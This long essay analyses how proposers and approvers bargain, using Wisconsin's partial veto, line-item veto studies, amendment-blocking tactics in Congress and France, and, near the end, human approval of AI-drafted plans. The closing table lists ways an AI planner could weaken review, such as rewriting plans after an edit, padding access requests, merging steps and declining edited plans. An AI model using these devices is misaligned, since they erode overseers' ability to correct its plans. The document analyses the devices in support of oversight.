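Evers was like the governor who wants 40 and receives a bill for 10, so a power to delete should have been useless to him. It worked because he deleted a limit on the increase rather than the increase itself. Governor Scott Walker, a Republican, used the same method in 2017. He turned a one-year restriction on school districts' taxes for energy projects into one lasting 1,001 years, according to WXPR's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means* (2026).

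The number 402 matters less than it seems to, because the legislature can change the law in any later budget. The veto's lasting effect was to change the default. Under the original bill, the governor and the legislature would have had to agree to continue the increases after two years. Now the increases continue unless the two agree to stop them or two-thirds of each house overrides the governor. The state senate voted to override the 2023 veto, but the assembly declined to hold a vote.

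The power applies only to bills that appropriate money. *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) describes a second case from 2025, in which the court unanimously threw out another of Evers's partial vetoes because the bill appropriated no money. The legislature can therefore protect the wording of a new programme by funding it in a separate bill.

### When deletion becomes writing

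Two taxpayers challenged the 402-year veto, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld it four to three in April 2025. The majority considered only the remaining text and treated the size of the policy change as irrelevant. Under the court's earlier decisions, that text must be a complete and workable law related to the original bill. In 1990 voters also barred the governor from striking letters to make new words, and in 2008 they barred combining parts of different sentences into a new one.

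On this approach, a governor's power depends on how the legislature phrases a bill. If the bill had said "for two years", Evers could not have made the increase last 402 years, but he might have made it permanent by striking the whole phrase.

The taxpayers argued that 402 years cannot be "part" of two years. They relied on a 1995 decision that let a governor cross out $350,000 and write in $250,000 because the smaller sum is part of the larger. The court refused to extend this reasoning from money to time, although McCarthy notes that the majority did not agree on one rationale. The taxpayers' test is also hard to apply when the change is not in quantity. In 1976 the court had allowed a governor to strike words so that optional local referendums on tax increases became compulsory, and it is hard to say whether a compulsory referendum is more or less than an optional one.

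Justice Brian Hagedorn argued in dissent that a veto is a power to refuse, so any policy that survives one must be one the legislature itself passed, and the legislature never voted for increases lasting until 2425. His argument matches the ordinary meaning of a veto, but applied strictly it would also rule out reductions, because a legislature that passes a figure of 80 has not voted for 40.

The setter model suggests a different test, whether the legislature would have done better to pass nothing. A legislature that wants 100 and passes 80 loses something if the governor cuts the figure to 40, but it still prefers 40 to 0. But a legislature that wants 10 would rather pass nothing than see its bill for 10 become 40. So when a bill sets a single figure, a legislature that asks for no more than it wants won't regret passing it if the result falls between the status quo and the bill, but may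 regret it if the result goes beyond the bill. By this test, reducing an amount still counts as a veto, but turning two years into 402 counts as writing legislation.

The test is less helpful when items depend on each other. In the trade between schools and the road, the governor strikes one whole item. Hardly anyone would call that writing, yet it leaves the legislature worse off than with no bill. The Wisconsin court suggested in 1935 that a governor could strike only parts that were not essential to the rest, but it abandoned that limit in 1978.

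A 1996 US act let the president cancel individual spending items after signing a bill, and a cancellation stood if just over one-third of either house supported the president, according to Brookings' *Line item veto little beef and mostly bun*. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the act because cancelling part of a law amounts to amending it, which the Constitution requires Congress to do by passing a new bill. A federal item veto would therefore need a constitutional amendment.

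Some Wisconsin legislators proposed in 2025 to limit the governor to striking whole sections and reducing amounts, which would have brought the state closer to the others. Voters approved a different amendment in November 2026, by 50.7% to 49.3%. According to FOX6's *Wisconsin election results*, it bars the governor from using the partial veto to create or raise a tax or fee, or to authorise anyone else to do so. The amendment does not undo the 402-year increase, and governors can still strike words and digits to change other policies in an appropriation bill.

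## What line-item vetoes did to state budgets

The usual argument for a line-item veto is that it saves money. In January 1987 President Ronald Reagan asked Congress for the power that 43 governors had, so that he could remove "the boondoggles and pork" (quoted in Holtz-Eakin, 1988, *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*). Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether states with the veto spend less. They have paid less attention to whether it moves the mix of spending towards what the governor wants, or reduces the legislature's advantage as proposer.

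A line-item veto can change what a budget funds without changing its total. In the earlier case, the legislature wants 40 for schools and 40 for a road, and the governor wants the schools but not the road. If the governor also wants 40 for a hospital and can strike the road, the legislature may fund the hospital instead, provided it prefers the hospital to nothing. The total is 80 with or without the veto power, but with it the governor gets the budget they wanted.

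A change in the mix of spending doesn't prove that the proposer's advantage has shrunk, either. Measuring that advantage requires knowing which budget the governor would have chosen, and public records show only what the governor proposed. The data therefore give a partial answer on total spending, a weaker one on the mix, and almost none on the proposer's advantage.

### Total spending

Holtz-Eakin studied 48 states from 1966 to 1983. He first compared their averages for the whole period, adjusting for income, population, grants from other governments, financial assets and debts. States with an item veto spent about 1% less per person on current items such as salaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the standard error implies a 95% range from about 12% less to 11% more, so the veto might still save a substantial amount.

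The only clear difference was in capital spending, on things like roads and buildings. States with the veto spent about 22% more on it, contrary to Reagan's argument. But only about seven states lacked the veto, so other features of those states could account for the gap. Taking into account which party held the governorship and the legislature did not reveal a long-run saving either.

### Governors who face the other party

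A veto should matter most when the governor and the legislature want different things. To test this, Holtz-Eakin compared each state with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between states, such as a tradition of thrift. This method can show whether the item veto makes a difference when the party opposing the governor controls both houses of the legislature. It cannot measure the effect of having the veto on its own, because almost no state gained or lost it during the period.

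The table gives the estimated effect of the item veto in those years, for governors whose party had enough seats to block an override. Amounts are per person in 1972 dollars, and total spending is the sum of the three rows above it.

| | Typical amount | Effect under a Democratic governor | Effect under a Republican governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $227 | −$22.11 | −$0.60 |
| Capital spending | $70 | +$0.75 | −$10.68 |
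| Grants to local governments | $139 | +$13.16 | +$5.13 |
| Total spending | $436 | −$8.20 | −$6.15 |
| Taxes | $277 | +$7.49 | +$15.59 |
| Other revenue | $76 | −$11.38 | −$5.39 |

The veto changed the mix of spending much more than the total. Current spending fell by about 10% under Democratic governors, and capital spending fell by about 15% under Republicans, but grants to local governments rose under both. Total spending fell by less than 2% under either party. Deficits also fell, though under Republicans mostly because revenue rose.

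Holtz-Eakin calculated these amounts regardless of whether each estimate was statistically significant, and the comparison behind them rests on few cases. Judging from his figures, a governor without an item veto faced an opposing legislature in only 30 of the 864 state-years in the data, 17 with a Democratic governor and 13 with a Republican. It is also hard to tell whether the new mix was closer to what the governors wanted, because there is no obvious reason why Democratic governors in particular would want to cut current spending.

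He found no significant difference between governors who can only strike items and those who can also reduce amounts, but so few states allowed reductions that the test could easily have missed one. The setter model, however, predicts a large difference when a bill has a single item.

McCormack and Reingewertz (2018), in *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto*, re-examined the question using more detailed budget data. They too accounted for the governor's party, whether the other party controlled the legislature, and whether the legislature could override a veto. They concluded that the item veto has "very weak influence, if any" on governors' ability to shape the budget. This counts against Holtz-Eakin's short-run result, because more detailed data should make it easier to detect governors moving money from one purpose to another.

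### Taxes on either side of a majority

*Budgetary Separation of Powers in the American States and the Tax Level* (De Magalhães and Ferrero, 2009) models the ordinary veto as take-it-or-leave-it approval, in which the governor signs whatever the legislature passes because a veto would risk a shutdown. Suppose each party has the support of half the voters, and everyone pays the same tax. If the majority party raises the tax to fund benefits for its own supporters, those supporters pay only half the cost. A governor from the same party will leave the benefits in, but a governor from the other party who has an item veto will strike them, so the legislature has no reason to raise the tax.

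The model therefore predicts that, in states with the item veto, taxes will be higher when the governor's party controls the legislature. To test this, De Magalhães and Ferrero used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just below and just above a threshold, in this case half the seats in the lower house of the state legislature. The method assumes that chance largely decides which side these cases fall on. Their data covered 1,712 state-years from 38 states with the item veto, from 1960 to 2006.

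When the governor's party went from just under half the seats to just over half, state income, corporate and sales taxes rose from about 5% of the state's economy to 5.67%, an increase of 13%. State spending averages about 10% of the economy, so spending would rise by roughly 7% if the state spent all the extra tax. Taxes did not jump when the Democrats gained a majority, whoever was governor, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect one party's preference for higher taxes. Local property taxes, which the legislature does not set, did not jump significantly either.

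The estimate is imprecise because tax levels in the same state are similar from year to year. After allowing for this, the jump is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% range runs from about no change to a rise of more than a quarter. A wider band of seats around the threshold reduces the estimate to about 8%. De Magalhães and Ferrero left out Minnesota, partly because several of its governors had not been their own party's choice. Including it makes the jump smaller and no longer significant.

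A more serious problem is that taxes two years earlier show a similar jump, of 0.55 percentage points compared with 0.66 by the same method. The current year's seats cannot have caused that earlier jump. De Magalhães and Ferrero reply that divided government often lasts several years, so many of these states were already divided when they set the earlier taxes. They also find that the earlier jump loses significance among seat shares within three points of the threshold. But the current jump also loses significance within two points, because so few cases remain. States on either side of the threshold may therefore have had different taxes to begin with. The published version, *Separation of powers and the tax level in the U.S. states* (2015), still interprets the jump as a causal effect.

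Even if the jump is real, it shows the effect of divided government in states with the item veto, not the effect of the veto itself. Attributing the jump to the veto also requires showing that taxes do not jump in states without it. De Magalhães and Ferrero found no significant jump in nine such states, but they had only 292 state-years of data. They class North Carolina as a state where the governor could veto whole bills, although Holtz-Eakin notes that its governor had no veto at all in 1985.

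Holtz-Eakin's finding that the item veto raised taxes under opposition governors and the later study's findings can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Holtz-Eakin compared these governors with opposition governors who lacked the item veto, whereas De Magalhães and Ferrero compared them with governors whose party controlled the legislature. Holtz-Eakin's estimates imply that, in states with the item veto, taxes were 1% to 3% lower under divided government if the governor could block an override. The later study found a much larger effect in the same direction. The two studies conflict over states without the item veto, where Holtz-Eakin's estimates imply that divided government lowered taxes by 4% to 7%, while the later model predicts no change.

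### Why the studies disagree

Nearly every state has the item veto, so all of these studies rely on a small comparison group. Researchers can also compare few states before and after adoption. In De Magalhães and Ferrero's data, only four states adopted the veto: Iowa, Washington and West Virginia in 1969, and Maine in 1995. They note that studies comparing states at a single point in time also reached conflicting results.

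States also chose whether to adopt the veto. De Figueiredo (2003), in *Budget institutions and political insulation*, studied these choices from 1865 to 1994 and concluded that fiscal conservatives who feared losing power were the most likely to sponsor the veto, because they wanted it to restrain the more liberal legislatures they expected to follow. This could bias a comparison in either direction. A state with many fiscal conservatives may spend little with or without the veto, which would make the veto look effective. But if more liberal legislatures did follow, spending may have risen, and the veto would look useless even if spending would have risen further without it.

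Brown, whose own results come from simulations rather than state budgets, offers another reason why researchers find so little effect. States without the item veto may already get some of its benefits from single-subject rules. But by his count, four of the six states without an item veto (New Hampshire, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Vermont) have no single-subject rule either. The rule can therefore affect the comparison only in Indiana and Nevada, unless the other four have similar rules outside their constitutions.

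### Vetoes that governors never use

Like a right to amend, an item veto can change a budget without the governor using it. In the base example, if the governor can reduce amounts, the legislature knows that any sum above 40 will be cut to 40, so it may as well pass 40 and avoid a public veto. No veto is then recorded, although the bill would have been for 80 without the power to reduce. If the legislature passes 45 to please a local interest and the governor cuts it to 40, the recorded saving is 5, although the power has lowered spending by 40.

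A legislature can trim a bill in advance to avoid a veto, so the number of vetoes and the sums struck are poor measures of the governor's power. Comparing whole budgets is better, because those advance cuts show up as a smaller budget. But if the comparison finds no effect, the legislature may have merged items so that the governor could not strike them separately.

Brown reports that Dearden and Husted (1993) compared final budgets with governors' proposals and found spending somewhat closer to the proposals in states with the item veto. This is the most direct evidence that the veto moves budgets towards the governor, but a proposal is part of the bargaining and may not show what the governor wants. A governor who wants 40 but expects to have to accept 80 might propose 75 to appear to get their way. The final budget would then be close to the proposal but far from what the governor wanted.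 Brown also cites a 1998 paper by Strauch, which he knew only from a later summary, as finding that governors with an item veto propose systematically different budgets.

People who work on budgets may notice influence that budget figures don't show. Brown reports that Abney and Lauth surveyed state officials in 1997 and found a widespread belief that the item veto strengthens the governor. Holtz-Eakin describes an earlier survey by the same researchers, which concluded that governors used the veto mainly for partisan ends. Both results are consistent with the veto affecting what states spend money on more than how much they spend, though officials may overestimate a power they see governors use in public.

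De Magalhães and Ferrero's study of taxes comes closest, of the studies here, to measuring the proposer's advantage. If their explanation is right, the item veto stops the majority party from taxing everyone to pay for benefits to its own supporters. But they did not track who received the money, so the evidence for that explanation is indirect.

*Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) shows how the proposer's advantage could disappear without any fall in total spending. Suppose one project is worth 1 to each of two parties, and each party also has its own project, worth 0.8 to itself and −0.2 to the other. One party controls the legislature and the other holds the governorship. Under an ordinary veto, the legislature combines the shared project with its own. It gains 1.8 and the governor's party gains 0.8, so the governor signs. A governor with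 an item veto would strike the legislature's project, leaving only the shared one, which is worth 1 to each party.

Both parties would do better to fund all three projects, which would give each 1.6. The item veto prevents this deal in any single year, as it did in the earlier trade between schools and a road. Fox and Polborn suggest letting the legislature strike further items after the governor has done so. The governor would then leave both projects in, because the legislature could retaliate.

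Over many years, parties that expect to take turns in power may keep to the three-project deal without any such rule, because each fears what will happen if the deal breaks down. In years of divided government, a breakdown would leave each party with a payoff of 1 under the item veto, compared with an average of 1.3 under the ordinary veto, since each would control the legislature about half the time. Because a breakdown is worse under the item veto, the deal is easier to sustain. A state with the item veto might then fund three projects in years when a state with only an ordinary veto funds two. Fox and Polborn offer this as one possible reason why so many studies find that the item veto has little effect on total spending, but they do not test it on state budgets.

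## How proposers weaken a right to amend

Legislatures can weaken an item veto by merging the items that a governor would strike, which may be one reason why the veto has so little visible effect on state budgets. A proposer can also weaken a right to amend by undoing an amendment after the vote, preventing a separate vote on it, filling the available slots for amendments, or writing the plan so that amending it achieves little. The approver formally keeps the right, but the outcome stays closer to what the proposer wanted.

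### Having the last word

A bill must pass both chambers of Congress in the same words. When the chambers pass different versions, they can send the bill to a conference committee, where negotiators from each chamber write a single text. Both chambers then vote on that text and cannot amend it. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argued that this gives the committee that wrote the bill a veto over amendments, because its members are usually among the negotiators. If they dislike how the House changed their bill, they can refuse to agree on a text, and the status quo stands.

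This veto can defeat an amendment without anyone using it. Suppose Ann, Ben and the committee's chair have one vote each. Compared with the status quo, the committee's bill would leave the chair better off by 50 and Ben by 20, but Ann worse off by 10. Ann moves an amendment that would instead leave her and Ben each better off by 30 and the chair worse off by 10. If the floor vote were final, Ann and Ben would pass it. But the chair prefers the status quo to the amended bill and would kill it in conference, so Ben would gain nothing. Ben therefore votes against the amendment to secure his gain of 20, even though he prefers the amended bill, and to an observer he seems to be deferring to the committee's expertise.

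Ann has a reason to move the amendment anyway, because she prefers the status quo to the bill. Ben may find it hard to explain to his constituents why he opposed an amendment that would have gained them more. If he votes for it, the chair's veto keeps the status quo in place.

The threat of a later veto works only if the proposer would carry it out. In the base example, where the status quo is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 100, the proposer would rather have 40 than nothing, so a veto doesn't protect it from an amendment to 40. The veto can even help the approver. A proposer whose ideal is 10 brings no plan if it expects an amendment to 40. If it can veto the amended plan, it can bring one, because it will refuse anything above 20. The approver then amends the plan to 20 and loses 20, instead of the 40 it would lose if no plan came.

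Shepsle and Weingast checked who sat on the conferences of 1981 to 1983. A negotiator on an appropriations bill came from outside the Appropriations Committees only once, and outsiders made up about 1% or less of the negotiators on most other bills. In a sample of 27 conferences, members of the subcommittee that had handled the bill made up about 90% of the House's negotiators and 80% of the Senate's. These figures show that committees were in a position to overturn amendments, but not how often they did so.

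Krehbiel disputed the theory in *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (1987), an exchange with Shepsle and Weingast, arguing that committees never had a veto their chambers could not bypass. Shepsle and Weingast had already conceded part of this in their notes. After a failed conference, the chambers can appoint new negotiators or send amendments back and forth, although the delay often does irreparable harm. The model also does not explain why the Speaker, who picks the House's negotiators, keeps choosing them from the committee. A majority that cared enough about an amendment could probably have protected it. Congress also holds far fewer conferences now than in the 1980s.

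A proposer gains more from the right to amend a bill last than from the right to veto it last, because an amendment can restore the original bill while a veto can only restore the status quo. Heller's *Making Policy Stick* (2001) studies parliaments in which the minister responsible for a bill can amend it late in the process, when no one else can. He argues that ministers use this power to limit the damage from hostile amendments and to punish disloyal coalition parties by changing the bill at their expense.

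### Preventing a separate vote

The French constitution of 1958 gives the government two ways to avoid votes on amendments it dislikes. Under Article 44.3, the "package vote", it can make a chamber decide by a single vote on all or part of a bill, including only the amendments that the government has proposed or accepted. Members can still write and defend other amendments, but they cannot vote on them separately. Under Article 49.3, the prime minister can stake the government's survival on a bill in the National Assembly, the lower house. The bill then passes without a vote unless deputies file a motion of censure within 24 hours and a majority of all deputies votes for the motion. Since 2008, prime ministers have been able to do this only for budget bills and one other bill per session.

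In 2023 the government used both articles for a pension reform that raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64. It called a package vote in the Senate, which approved the reform by 195 votes to 112. In the Assembly it used Article 49.3, and a motion of censure fell nine votes short.

The package vote turns a bill that members could amend into a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, so the outcome in the base example is 80 again. Article 49.3 also changes what happens if the approver refuses. Suppose a deputy whose ideal is 40 faces a status quo of 0 and counts the government's fall as a further loss of 20. Refusing now means a loss of 60 instead of 40, so this deputy will accept anything up to 100. The threat does not sway deputies who want the government to fall. In December 2024, such deputies brought down Prime Minister Michel Barnier after he used Article 49.3 to pass a social security budget.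 Heller warns that staking the government on a bill can be "suicidal" and presents the minister's last amendment as a safer tool.

Huber's *Restrictive procedures and policy conflict* explains that the drafters of the constitution defended both procedures as a way to stabilise governments. His earlier study, *Restrictive Legislative Procedures in France and the United States* (1992), found that French governments used them on the same types of bills that often get closed rules in Congress, those that distribute benefits or cut across the responsibilities of several committees. Members could keep amending these bills in favour of their own districts, so some package votes may protect a workable bargain. But Huber also found that governments used the package vote more often when they lacked a majority or led a divided coalition. Hostile amendments are most likely to pass then, which suggests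 that the procedure does more than save time.

### Leaving no room for amendments

The US Senate limits how many amendments to a bill can be pending at once, and a diagram called the amendment tree shows the available places. When several senators want to speak, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first, so the leader can fill every place before anyone else gets a turn. The leader's amendments can be trivial, such as changing the bill's effective date by a day. Other senators can then offer amendments only if the leader makes room or every senator agrees.

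In May 2014 Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, filled every amendment slot on a bipartisan energy-efficiency bill so that other senators could not offer their own amendments. Republicans wanted votes on several, including one to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and refused to let the bill proceed without those votes. The motion to end debate got 55 votes when it needed 60. As in the House, members who could not amend the bill could still reject it, but that meant losing a bill many of them supported.

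A leader can also restrict amendments by limiting the time allowed for them. Members who get an hour to amend a bill of several hundred pages can change very little of it. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes control over agendas and debating time as an effective and little-noticed tool for would-be autocrats, though such powers exist in all legislatures.

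Committees have also punished members who try to amend their bills. Shepsle and Weingast recount how Senator James Buckley of New York tried to cut spending from a bill of local river and harbour projects. The only project he managed to remove, with help from the chairman of the Senate Public Works Committee, was in New York. Expected retaliation protects the proposer as any other fixed burden on amending would. Shepsle and Weingast think punishment works best when a committee regularly brings out bills that benefit many districts, because it can then take a benefit away from one member without upsetting the rest.

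### Merging and padding

In the earlier example, the governor wants 40 for schools and no road. The legislature can combine the two items into one of 80 for "public works" and require that half go to the road. A governor who can only strike items must then accept both the schools and the road, or neither.

Utah's 2008 bill, which contained 14 policy changes, applied the same method to a whole bill. In Washington State, the governor can strike whole sections of an ordinary bill but nothing smaller, which gives the legislature a reason to write long sections. The state's supreme court held in *Washington State Legislature v. Lowry* (1997) that the governor must accept how the legislature divides a bill into sections, unless it has obviously drawn them to evade the veto. A legislature can usually avoid that exception by giving another reason for keeping two provisions together.

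A governor who can reduce amounts is better protected, since cutting the item from 80 to 40 removes as much money as striking the road. But if the condition still sends half of the remaining money to the road, the schools get only 20, so the governor would also need to strike the condition.

Proposers can pad their requests to get around an approver who reduces amounts by rule of thumb. A proposer who wants 100 and expects a cut of 20% asks for 125. The cut brings the figure back to 100, so the approver's apparent saving of 25 is not real. If the approver suspects this and wants to bring the total down to 80, it has to cut 125 by 36%. A proposer who expects a 36% cut will then ask for about 156. Aaron Wildavsky described this cycle among US federal agencies in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). Agencies padded their requests because they expected cuts, and officials made the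 cuts because they expected padding. An agency that asked for exactly what it needed would have received less than that.

Padding does not work against an approver that knows what it wants. In the base example, the approver cuts the figure to 40 whether the proposer asks for 80 or 156. Approvers resort to percentage cuts when they can't judge how much a programme needs, so padding is another way a proposer benefits from being better informed.

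A proposer can also pad a plan with an item it does not want. An approver who feels obliged to strike something may strike that item and leave the rest alone.

### When one party makes every proposal

A majority may even vote to give up its right to amend. In *Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, Banks (1999) studies a legislature that chooses between an open and a closed rule after seeing the committee's bill, whereas Gilligan and Krehbiel's House chooses beforehand. If the bill sets a single figure, members know that amendments would move it to the median member's ideal, and no committee bill can win a majority against that. With more than one issue, a majority almost always prefers some other bill to whatever amendments would produce. The committee looks for such a bill that it also prefers, and the majority then votes for a closed rule to prevent amendments to it. Banks finds that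 the legislature almost always chooses the closed rule in this case.

A proposer who can make several proposals in a row has still more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a single proposer offers a plan, and a majority chooses between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect.

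Their example has four possible plans and needs only three voters, whom we again call Ann, Ben and Cara. The status quo is Z.

| | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | W | X | Y | Z |
| Ann | Z | W | X | Y |
| Ben | X | Y | Z | W |
| Cara | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer the status quo to W. Yet if there are three rounds, the proposer gets W.

In the last round, the proposer offers its favourite among the plans that a majority prefers to the default. It can replace Z with Y, Y with X, or X with W. If there is only one round, the outcome is therefore Y.

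With two rounds, the proposer again starts by offering Y. If the voters accept it, they will end up with X, and if they reject it, they will end up with Y. Ann and Ben prefer X to Y, so they accept.

With three rounds, accepting Y in the first round leads to W. Rejecting Y leaves Z in place with two rounds to go, which leads to X. Ann and Cara prefer W to X, so they accept Y, then X, then W.

Cara would like the group to reject everything until the last round, when her favourite, Y, would pass. But she knows that if the group rejected the first proposal, Ann and Ben would accept Y in the second round, and the group would end up with X, her least favourite. The voters could keep Z only by binding themselves to refuse every proposal, and Ben and Cara would be tempted to break that promise for Y. So repeated rejection does not protect the voters, even though they understand what the proposer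 is doing.

Ali and colleagues prove that the proposer gets its favourite plan, whatever the status quo, under these conditions:

- One party makes every proposal and can adapt each one to the results of earlier votes.
- There are enough rounds, and everyone learns in time which will be the last.
- For every plan except the proposer's favourite, there is another plan that both the proposer and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call this manipulability.

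Manipulability fails when the group is choosing a single figure and the proposer disagrees with the median voter. In the base example, the proposer can move the figure from 0 to 80, but a majority whose median member wants 40 will accept nothing above 80, so more rounds don't help. Manipulability almost always holds when there are three or more issues and voters judge plans by their distance from an ideal. It also holds when the plan can move money from one member to another, in which case three rounds are enough under majority rule. A proposer facing a decision on one figure can therefore gain by adding local projects or other issues to the bill, even issues on which it already has what it wants.

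Requiring a larger majority gives less protection than one might expect. If a plan that divides money needs 90 votes out of 100, the proposer needs more rounds, but ten are enough. If one member's consent is required, as a single approver's always is, the theorem for such plans fails because the proposer can no longer take from that member with the others' support.

The proposer can lose this power if there is no deadline. In the example, a majority would refuse to move from Y to X because it knows the proposer would propose W next, so the outcome would be Y. Ben and Cara prefer Y to W, but Ann does not. More generally, a proposer does no better with unlimited rounds than with one, and sometimes does worse. Proposers therefore have an incentive to create a deadline, for instance by tying the plan to a vote on the government's debt limit.

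Letting someone else propose can also change the outcome. If Cara makes the last proposal in the example, she can get a majority to replace W or Z with Y, and X with Z. The original proposer can then do no better than Y, whatever it offers in the first two rounds. This protects Cara but not necessarily the others, and Ann likes Y least of all. Ali and colleagues cite a 2006 model of local spending projects in which proposers take turns and the last one gets almost complete control. The right to propose protects the whole group better if nobody knows in advance who will propose last, as in Baron and Ferejohn's random draws.

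The label on the procedure matters less than who writes the proposals. Ali and colleagues get the same result when the first plan to pass takes effect at once and when the proposer can put the current default to a final vote at any time. They call the second procedure an open rule, but the same party still writes every proposal.

This result is theoretical and requires voters to reason several steps ahead. In the example, though, voters who never look ahead also end up with W, because a majority prefers each new plan to the one before it. The paper cites evidence that committee chairs have disproportionate influence, which fits the theory but could have other causes.

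### Counterparts in plan-approval software

Software that asks a person to approve an AI system's plan can have features that weaken the right to edit in similar ways. The table is an analogy, not a list of documented abuses. These features can weaken the right even if neither the planner nor the software's designer intends it. A designer might add a countdown to save time, and a planner might write a broad step to keep the plan short. If the planner has no preference about the outcome, these features still keep the result close to the first draft, even if that draft is mistaken.

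| Device | Software feature with a similar effect |
|---|---|
| Veto over the amended plan | The system can decline to carry out an edited plan, which leaves the task undone |
| Last amendment | The system rewrites the plan after the edit and runs it without another review |
| Package vote | People can comment on any step, but one button approves the whole plan with only the changes the system has adopted |
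| Staking the government on a bill | Declining the plan also discards work the person wants to keep |
| Filling the amendment tree | The review screen has room for a few questions, and the system chooses them all |
| Limiting debate | The plan starts automatically after a short countdown |
| Punishing amenders | Any edit, however small, triggers a slow and expensive rerun of the whole plan |
| Merging items | A step is too broad to strike, such as "update the database and move the customer records" |
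| Padding | The plan asks for more time, money or access than the task needs, so a routine cut removes only the excess |
| Making every proposal | A team approves one step at a time by majority vote, each approved step becomes the new starting point, and only the system can suggest the next |

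## Dividing an AI-drafted plan into parts that can be approved separately

A person can strike a bad step from an AI system's plan only if the plan lists that step separately. Even then, the remaining steps may no longer work, or the person may no longer want them. Striking a step is easy when no step's value or feasibility depends on the others. Otherwise, the person has to know how the steps depend on one another.

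### Two kinds of dependence

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system to improve her website, and it proposes three steps. Step A installs a faster search engine, step B moves the product catalogue to a new database, and step C repairs the sign-up form. To the owner, A is worth 5, B is worth −3 because the move will disrupt sales, and C is worth 2. The whole plan is worth 4, and if the steps are independent, striking B raises that to 7.

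Now suppose the new search engine can read only the new database. Without B, it finds nothing, which is worse than the old search, so A is then worth −2. If the owner strikes only B, she gets −2 from A and 2 from C, or 0 in total. If she also strikes A, she is left with C, which is worth only 2. Her best choice is to accept the whole plan, including the step she dislikes.

If she could only accept or reject the whole plan, she would accept it and get 4 whether or not A needs B. Striking B gets her 3 more than that if the steps are independent, but 4 less if A needs B. When she is unsure, she should strike B only if she thinks the chance that A needs it is below three in seven. At even odds, she would accept the whole plan and get 4, as if she had no right to strike. If she could first find out whether A needs B, she would get 7 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 5.5.

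The search engine depends on the database for a technical reason. Other steps would work alone, but the approver wants one only if the other goes ahead. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give the example of a voter who supports both longer prison sentences and new prisons. But because the existing prisons are overcrowded, this voter would rather have neither than longer sentences alone. Another voter might like either of two bond issues but fear that passing both would damage the state's credit rating. Economists call the first pair complements and the second substitutes. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that in both cases the best vote on one issue depends on what happens to the other.

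An AI planner can identify technical dependencies by examining the website, but it cannot learn what the owner wants that way. It can still give her facts that matter to her, such as the total cost.

*Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter, defines a set of proposals as separable for a voter if the voter's ranking of the possible outcomes within the set does not depend on what happens to the proposals outside it. The voter's preferences are fully separable if this holds for every set. Brams and colleagues use a weaker condition called independence, which requires that the voter either always wants a given proposal to pass or always wants it to fail, whatever happens to the others. A lone approver with independent preferences can decide on each step separately and still get the combination they like best.

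Even this weaker condition holds for only 8 of the 24 possible strict rankings with two proposals, and for 384 of 40,320 with three. But these proportions are a poor guide to how often real preferences are dependent, because people do not choose rankings at random. The shop owner, for example, would probably like a working sign-up form whatever happened to the search engine.

### Ten steps can offer 1,024 choices or 11

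A graph of the plan can show technical dependence, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any step that needs it. The approver can keep any set of steps that includes everything its members need. The number of such sets varies enormously between plans of the same length.

| Structure of a ten-step plan | Sets the approver can keep |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps | 1,024 |
| One step that the nine others need | 513 |
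| Two separate chains of five | 36 |
| One chain of ten | 11 |

If a plan has ten independent steps, the approver can keep or strike each one, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions, including the full plan and an empty one. When each step depends on the one before it, the approver can only choose where to stop, so there are just 11 versions, from no steps to all ten.

More choices do not guarantee a better outcome. If the approver likes all ten steps, having 1,024 choices leads to no better result than having one. A chain may also offer fewer useful choices than it has stopping points. If ten steps move a catalogue from one database to another, stopping after the sixth may leave half the products in each, so the only useful choices are to approve all ten steps or none.

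A numbered list makes every plan look as if each step depends on the one before it, because it shows the order of the steps but not their dependencies. If the planner wrongly declares that ten independent steps depend on each other in this way, it reduces the combinations the approver can choose from 1,024 to 11. If it leaves out real dependencies, the approver may strike a step that others depend on.

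*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays a plan for several AI agents as a graph. Each step appears on a card with its task, the agent assigned to it, and its inputs and outputs. Lines between the cards show which steps use another step's output. The user can add or delete steps and lines, and can run one step and look at its output before running the rest. The user can also select a few steps and ask the planner to redo only those, while keeping the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan. The paper contrasts this with mainstream assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research, where users typically ask for changes to a plan by chat.

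AMBIPOM's lines record data that passes between steps, so they can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, step 3 might delete old files to make room for what step 8 will download, even though no data passes between them. The lines also cannot show that a person wants one step only if another goes ahead.

### What the planner needs to disclose

To use a right to strike well, the approver needs to know what each step requires, what it produces and what would fail without it. For any step the approver might object to, the planner should also offer an alternative. In the case where the new search engine needs the new database, the shop owner's plan could include a table like this:

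| Step | Needs | Produces | What fails without it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Install the new search engine | The catalogue in the new database, from B | Faster search | No other step | Speed up the old search engine |
| B. Move the catalogue | Access to the old database | The catalogue in the new database | The new search engine finds nothing | Copy only product names and prices |
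| C. Repair the sign-up form | Nothing from A or B | A working form | No other step | None |

Suppose copying only names and prices causes much less disruption, so it is worth −1 to the owner instead of −3. With this alternative, the plan is worth 6 to her. She could not have reached that value by striking steps, and she may not know enough about databases to have thought of the alternative herself. A planner that offers alternatives therefore gives her some of the benefit of a right to amend without making her draft the amendment.

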